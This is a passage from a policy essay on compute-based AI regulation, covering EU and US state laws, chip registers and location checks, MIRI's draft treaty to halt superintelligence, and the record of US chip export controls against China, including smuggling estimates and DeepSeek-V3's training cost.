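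The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that officials can demand documents, access a model to test it, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets them ask for source code, but only for a model they are evaluating.

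California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold and, after amendments, much the same duties. However, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

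These laws cover very few developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from roughly a dozen developers, and the number has grown since. California publishes no list of the developers subject to its fuller duties, but there are probably between five and ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

None of the three laws caps the computing power used for training. A company may train a model with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ FLOP in any of these places if it completes the required paperwork, tests and security work. The laws are therefore good evidence that legislators can regulate some AI without regulating all software, but they don't show that anyone could enforce a ban.

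Compute thresholds also miss dangerous models that need little compute. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the criteria for registering models may not track risk. They mention a small drug-discovery model that proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours on a company's own server. No sensible training threshold would cover it. They suggest considering other points of control, such as the laboratories and suppliers a poisoner would also need. European law partly allows for this problem. Under its preamble, regulators should adjust the compute threshold over time and supplement it with capability tests, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out.

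### Tools for checking what developers report

A government that wanted to check developers' figures, or to enforce a real limit, would need more than a notification form. The main tools, from the least intrusive to the most, stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Tool | What officials learn | Who checks | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre reports | Owner, site, size | National regulator | Owners who stay silent | Exists for energy use in the EU |
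| Cloud customer checks | Who rents how many chips | Cloud company | Developers with their own chips | Narrow American rule on Chinese firms |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | National or international body | Older chips nobody declares | Proposed |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chipmaker or exporter | What the chip is doing | In an American bill |
| Inspection of training | What declared chips are computing | Inspectors on site | Undeclared sites | Proposed |

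**Data-centre reports.** Since 2024, European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use. The rule serves climate policy and doesn't require them to report how many AI chips they have. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer by requiring owners to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their theoretical maximum. Hardly any cluster was that large at the time, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A regulator can check such reports against satellite images and electricity records.

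**Cloud customer checks.** A cloud company already knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent, so it could report large orders without opening their files. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those who train large models, but the proposal stalled. The department brought in a narrower rule in November 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes it as a first step toward keeping Chinese firms off clusters that could train advanced models. Customers who use another company's name or split their work among providers are much harder to recognise.

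The most detailed proposal for a chip register is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every sizeable cluster, and to update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't easily hide a working chip by reporting it as broken.

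#### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A register records where a chip ought to be. A *ping* can test whether it is there:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most 300,000 kilometres a second × delay ÷ 2.

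If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key. Ordinary internet delays make the result imprecise, and a chip that doesn't answer may be smuggled, broken or switched off.

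The Chip Security Act would apply this idea, or a weaker form of it, to exported American chips. A 2025 version required location verification, according to text from the House Rules Committee (2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That version wouldn't require chipmakers to include location tracking or remote shutdown, and would let the commerce secretary waive parts of it, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

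The committee's text allows "periodic" audits at the buyer's site as one of several mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects a visit can prepare for it. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. The committee's text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

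The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could track chips, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia has since told specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. Some form of tracking now seems feasible, though a determined owner may still find ways to defeat it.

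The Act was not yet law in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of passing. It would help enforce export controls but would not limit AI training inside the United States.

#### Inspecting a training run

To learn what chips are computing, inspectors need the owner's cooperation or access to the site. They don't have to repeat the whole run. The developer could save the model's weights at, say, 1,000 points and declare the code and data it used between each point and the next. An inspector would choose some intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results. If the developer has lied about a share *f* of the intervals, the chance that *k* checks find at least one false one is

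1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If 5% of the intervals are false, 60 checks catch the lie about 95% of the time and use 6% as much compute as the run itself. Tiny rounding differences between chips mean the results won't match exactly, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

Inspectors can also limit what chips do. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, at least with 2025 methods, so slow cables could restrict a data centre to running finished models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. Until such monitoring is ready, they expect inspectors to be present continuously, much as American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

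### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

MIRI's draft combines nearly all these tools and adds the prohibition that existing laws lack. It would work as follows:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Many large models are already public, and their weights can't be recalled, but this limit would stop anyone from improving them much.
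- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see all the code and data. It may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

The prohibition would be severe, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times that amount. Today's AI applications could still run under supervision, but developers could no longer train their successors in the usual way. A TechCentral.ie column on the proposal is therefore only partly right that the threshold would leave these applications unaffected. The draft does allow exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

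States would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming faster, less precise arithmetic than in the table above. So a small laboratory could keep its machines and do modest work, but would struggle to break the prohibition alone.

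Scher and colleagues are right that nobody would cross this line with a few old gaming consoles. But the draft also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, and it counts graphics processors as AI chips. Under a literal reading, 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each in one building would exceed the limit. Some visual-effects studios and gaming cafés might therefore have to register unless negotiators wrote an exception, but this would still be far from controlling all computers.

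#### What inspectors could miss

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They say it is unclear whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think that finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. The legal limit is 16 H100s, so the draft forbids clusters much smaller than those an outsider could be confident of detecting.

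In a year, 1,000 hidden H100s could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirteen times the draft's limit of 10²⁴. That is only about a fortieth of Grok 4's estimated compute, so the draft would still make a secret race much slower than an open one. But governments that distrust each other couldn't be sure of each other's compliance just by searching for hidden chips.

The draft tries to close the gap with sales records, interviews, asylum for whistleblowers and surprise inspections. A suspected state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. As written, either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites, and a veto would look suspicious. Still, the two countries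 would be asking everyone else to accept inspections that they could refuse.

#### Enforcement

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement doesn't need every country to join, as long as its members control advanced chips, factories and cloud access. Members would first deny AI chips and the machines that make them to states that stay outside. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans. The draft authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

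Scher and colleagues point to the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. Those attacks show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that it would be safe to attack a country with its own nuclear weapons. Most of the states best able to build frontier AI have nuclear weapons or allies that do. A state that had promised not to retaliate might retaliate anyway once it was bombed. Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out.

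The draft agreement acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist, and offers a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. TechCentral.ie's columnist accepts that cutting off chips could work, but doubts that voters would support it when a country with looser rules could gain a huge economic advantage. The draft's answer to this race between countries depends on leaders coming to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves.

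### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on chips doesn't stop people from finding ways to train a better model on the same chips. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, or methods that need much less compute;
- ways to train a model across scattered sites;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

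States would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and put auditors in the organisations that worry them most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Work on medical diagnosis, new materials or other specific applications would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

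By restricting research, Scher and colleagues partly concede the claim that regulating AI requires controlling all code. A researcher can break such a rule with only a whiteboard, which a chip register can't detect. But they say that controlling chips alone isn't enough. Their draft has to hold for decades, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. So they propose to control what a fairly small group of specialists may study, to avoid controlling everyone's computers.

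A rule limited to research that "materially" advances superintelligence would cover much less than "all software". It would never affect most programmers, and officials could enforce it without searching laptops at random. But the definition problem would be just as hard. Officials would have to decide whether a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train also "materially" advances superintelligence, and a cautious university might drop the work before asking them.

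The precedents are also mixed. Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider those rules. They also cite the old export controls on encryption, which failed to keep the encryption program PGP in the country. Asilomar was more successful, but the scientists there replaced a short pause with safety rules that let most of the research go ahead, a much milder restriction than a ban of several decades. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI methods would also face First Amendment challenges. A treaty wouldn't remove that obstacle, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

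Whether rules on computing power must also limit research depends on their aim. The European and American thresholds work without any limit on research because they only identify who has duties. Chip controls might be enough for a halt of a year or two, since methods would have less time to improve. Stopping progress for decades requires control over knowledge.

### Privacy and concentration of power

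Inspectors who see all of a developer's training data may see medical records, bank details or trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access, a log of what inspectors read and a ban on removing storage devices. These precautions would reduce leaks but not eliminate them, and researchers would have little protection from officials who wanted to know about more than their work. Military and intelligence data centres are a harder problem. The draft allows them gentler inspections, but other countries may consider this unfair and see these sites as obvious places to hide activity from inspectors.

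It would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would approve every sizeable training run in the world, choose which other states could join the council and veto any change. Either could use the system against companies or critics it disliked. Guha and colleagues raise a related worry that ordinary licensing laws may protect powerful companies from competition.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement, and suggest narrow powers and public reporting to prevent this. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because they think that without a halt, between one and ten people at some company might control a superintelligence with almost no public oversight. This argument persuades only people who already think that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and that its makers could control it. Someone who expects slower progress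 would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen. For that person, a reporting law with a high threshold is a much better choice.

### Training across many sites

Rules that depend on finding large buildings are weaker if developers can train one model across many small ones. Training this way is normally very slow because the chips have to combine their corrections to every weight after each step. For the imaginary model, that means sending about 200 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour over a gigabit connection, and a run may need hundreds of thousands of steps. Newer methods let each site train on its own for perhaps 500 steps before sharing anything, and they compress the data it sends.

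Large companies already split training runs between their own data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But each of those centres was huge and had fast private connections to the others. Splitting a run between a few huge sites doesn't hide it from a regulator who counts chips.

Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. The company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024. It has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026, a group called Templar released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, apparently the largest documented run of this kind at the time. This is a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and a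 twentieth of the European threshold for systemic risk, but it is eight times the computing power used for INTELLECT-1 sixteen months earlier and almost half the amount at which MIRI's draft would prohibit training.

So this kind of training is hardly a threat to the existing laws yet, but it is already a serious problem for a limit as low as 10²⁴. At the speeds in the table, a run of that size needs about 290 H100s for 100 days. Eighteen or nineteen sites with no more than 16 chips each could supply them, if the slow connections between sites didn't delay the training. The draft would still make this illegal because it treats chips working on the same task as one cluster wherever they are, though such clusters would be hard to find.

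Scher and colleagues rely on several obstacles to secret training across many small sites. The limit on each site's memory makes large models awkward to train, the ban on research into such training would keep the methods from improving, and sellers would watch for unusual chip purchases. These obstacles grow with the size of the training run. To match Grok 4 in 100 days, a developer would need about 9,000 sites of 16 chips each, and thousands of people would have to keep quiet about them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP might need only a few dozen people, so a government would depend much more on one of them deciding to talk.

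## What chip export controls have shown since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. No other government has restricted the physical inputs to AI on a comparable scale, so the results are the best available evidence on whether such restrictions work.

### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. BIS says they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The rules covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its H100 and legally sold the result to China as the H800.

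In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by replacing its connection speed test with one based on how much processing power a chip has for its size (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through a third country. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but very fast memory.

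The next round of controls targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist. A month later its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for chip manufacturers, after processors made by TSMC turned up in products from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

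In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped most countries' imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports that the caps were meant to push buyers into an approval scheme, which would show American officials who was using the chips and make smuggling harder. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

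After that, the controls became part of a wider bargain. Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In October the United States suspended for a year a rule that made it harder for blacklisted Chinese firms to buy through affiliates. In exchange, China paused new controls on rare earths, according to Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*.

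In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 but about 18 months behind the company's best. BIS said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Its conditions included a 25% tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

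The latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Most earlier restrictions remain. That week, Trump suggested the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Chips sold legally

China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) calculates that these chips had about as much processing power as 220,000 H100s.

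Very few H200s reached China at first. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as approved and not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still found negligible deliveries in July. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China.

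Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly fears that Nvidia's H200 chips have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. American controls can't explain all of that fall, because for some of the period China was unwilling to buy chips that the United States was willing to sell.

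### Smuggled chips and prosecutions

While the H800 was legal, there was less reason to smuggle chips. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or possibly the low thousands. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central figure of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS calculated that the sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

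Epoch AI estimated the total through 2025 in two ways, on the reasoning that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate seller and then reach a buyer in China:

1. For the supply side, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for cases nobody had discovered. This gave about 530,000.
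2. For the Chinese market, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the estimated sales of each. This gave about 700,000.

Combining the two produced a median of 660,000. Its range and those of earlier estimates are wide:

| Estimate | Years covered | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
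| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, and all of them rely on much the same journalism. The largest unknown is what share of smuggling gets noticed. Epoch AI allows for a range of 10% to 80%, and for a given number of known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

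Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route, although customs statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

Even the low end of the range is a serious failure of enforcement. The median equals about a third of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. A single developer with all of those chips could have carried out four training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. But the chips went to many buyers, often in lots of a few hundred, and resale prices could be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charged.

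American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion worth of servers sent to a front company, and allege that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. A smaller case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. Most of the other allegations in Epoch AI's count remain unproven.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

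### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

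Nobody outside these companies knows how much computing China rents. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025. That is an upper limit for China, since customers elsewhere rented from the same pool. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, that would be more than a million chips, so Jefferies evidently thinks the rentals are large. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

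The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of processing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed, and operators with such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The November rule is too new to have shown any effect.

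### What Huawei can make

Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, which can't buy ASML's EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

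Huawei also makes far fewer chips:

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and about a third of its chips for 2026 need stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Half of its chips use a slower kind of memory. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei then had to depend on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That forecast is much less certain than the count for 2026, because it depends on Chinese memory makers expanding roughly as analysts now expect.

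Huawei can still assemble a large cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. In theory, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. Its equipment draws 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is about 50% more than an H100 needs even when the H100's cooling is included. China can generate the extra electricity, so weaker chips make a large run more expensive but not impossible.

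Software has been a bigger obstacle than the hardware figures suggest. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still produced most of the answers DeepSeek's users received.

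### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek is also the main example for people who think the controls failed. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open-weight model, at what looked like a tiny cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

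The model has 671 billion weights, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a third of the European threshold for systemic risk. Each chip would have sustained about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible speed for an H800, so the reported chip-hours are believable.

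The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. According to DeepSeek's own report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* points out that it also excludes salaries and failed runs. The figure does not include the cost of buying the chips either. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that analysts at SemiAnalysis thought the figure was probably only a small part of the total bill and put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* blames the public reaction more than DeepSeek, which had stated the exclusions plainly.

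#### Did it show that the controls had failed?

Some people concluded that the controls were pointless because China could match American models with a few inferior chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He had an obvious commercial reason to say so, but the argument doesn't depend on his word. A Chinese company had built one of the world's best open-weight models even though the United States was trying to hold China back.

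Dario Amodei disagreed in a January 2025 essay. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older at about the cost this trend implied. He has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wants stricter controls.

Whether DeepSeek-V3 looks unusually efficient depends largely on which earlier model it is compared with. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. On that trend, a developer could have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about what DeepSeek used. But Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months before DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.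 Matching it in December 2024 would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same trend, and DeepSeek used about a seventh of that.

DeepSeek-V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so the first comparison understates what DeepSeek achieved. The second exaggerates it, because Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every weight for every token. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have been somewhat ahead of the trend, but not nearly far enough ahead to make chips unimportant.

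The H800s are also poor evidence that China can get around the controls, because they were legal when Nvidia sold them to China. They show that the 2022 rule was badly designed. It limited the speed of the connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around that by setting aside part of each chip to manage communication. The controls were also never meant to prevent a training run this small. Even under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could rent just under 750 H100s without needing a licence. At the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips could match DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over four months.

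Grok 4's estimated training run was about 150 times larger. DeepSeek's cluster would have taken nearly 24 years to finish it.

DeepSeek's own staff have described the chip shortage as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet Waves in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips were. In its report on a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had trained with less compute. A developer has some reason to blame its chips for its shortcomings, but Liang spoke before DeepSeek-V3 made his company famous, and the failed training run on Ascend chips supports what he said.

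#### Higher costs and a new supply

The evidence suggests that the controls made computing power more expensive for Chinese developers and limited how much they could gather. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing power sold or made since 2022 has ended up in China, including China's own chips, compared with 72% in the United States. Some of that difference would exist without the controls, because American companies have more money to spend on AI. Chinese developers still built very capable models, partly because methods kept improving and partly because they could learn from American work.

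The controls also gave China stronger reasons to make its own chips. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that China had made real progress on a domestic supply chain since 2022. Huawei also learns what is wrong with its Ascend chips faster when Chinese developers have to use them more.

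China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022, though, so it might have built much of this anyway. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. The production figures support him for the next few years. But if the controls delay China while encouraging it to replace its suppliers, they could look much worse over twenty years.

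### Why a general limit would be a different test

The United States wanted to slow China's AI development while its own companies bought as many chips as they could. The controls changed who got the chips, but there is no sign that they reduced global chip production. A general limit on AI training would also have to restrict American companies, and nothing since 2022 shows whether a government would do that.

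The rules also changed too often to show clearly how well export controls work. The H800 was legal for about a year. The H20 was legal, then restricted, then legal again, by which time Beijing no longer wanted it. Each announcement gave buyers a reason to stockpile before the next one, as they did with HBM. Some changes were unavoidable because BIS had to close loopholes in its own rules, but others were concessions in a trade dispute. A treaty could set stable rules, though negotiating it would probably set off a rush to buy chips.

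Most importantly, the Chinese government opposed the controls. Selling smuggled chips is not a crime in China, so dealers could advertise them online, and American investigators had to stop the trade from outside the country. If both governments had agreed to a limit, Chinese police could have arrested the dealers.

The H200s in Hong Kong suggest how much a government's cooperation might matter. When Beijing decided against large-scale imports, about 600,000 chips stayed outside mainland China, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled in. Several large internet companies still obtained about 10,000 each. Licensed shipments from a single well-known seller are also far easier to stop than smuggled ones, so this is only a hint of what cooperation could achieve.

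An agreement would also give developers in every member country, including the United States, new reasons to buy chips secretly, and a government that joined in bad faith could help them. Inspectors would start with incomplete records. Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 to build 290 such clusters.

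## Whether the rules would have to widen as AI gets cheaper

Robin Hanson's warning that rules for a few large firms would have to widen is the most serious version of the claim that regulating AI means controlling all code, because it accepts that regulators could begin with frontier developers and specialised chips. In full, the argument he made in September 2026 goes roughly like this:

1. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. Hanson gives a range of three to thirty.
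2. The number of countries, firms and other organisations that can make, buy or rent AI of a given power therefore grows quickly.
3. A regulator who wants to keep the same control over AI of that power has to supervise all of them, and eventually ordinary computers as well as AI chips.
4. No clear line separates AI from other software. A law could name the designs that developers use today, but they could switch to others.
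5. The regulator would therefore tend to end up covering most software and hardware.

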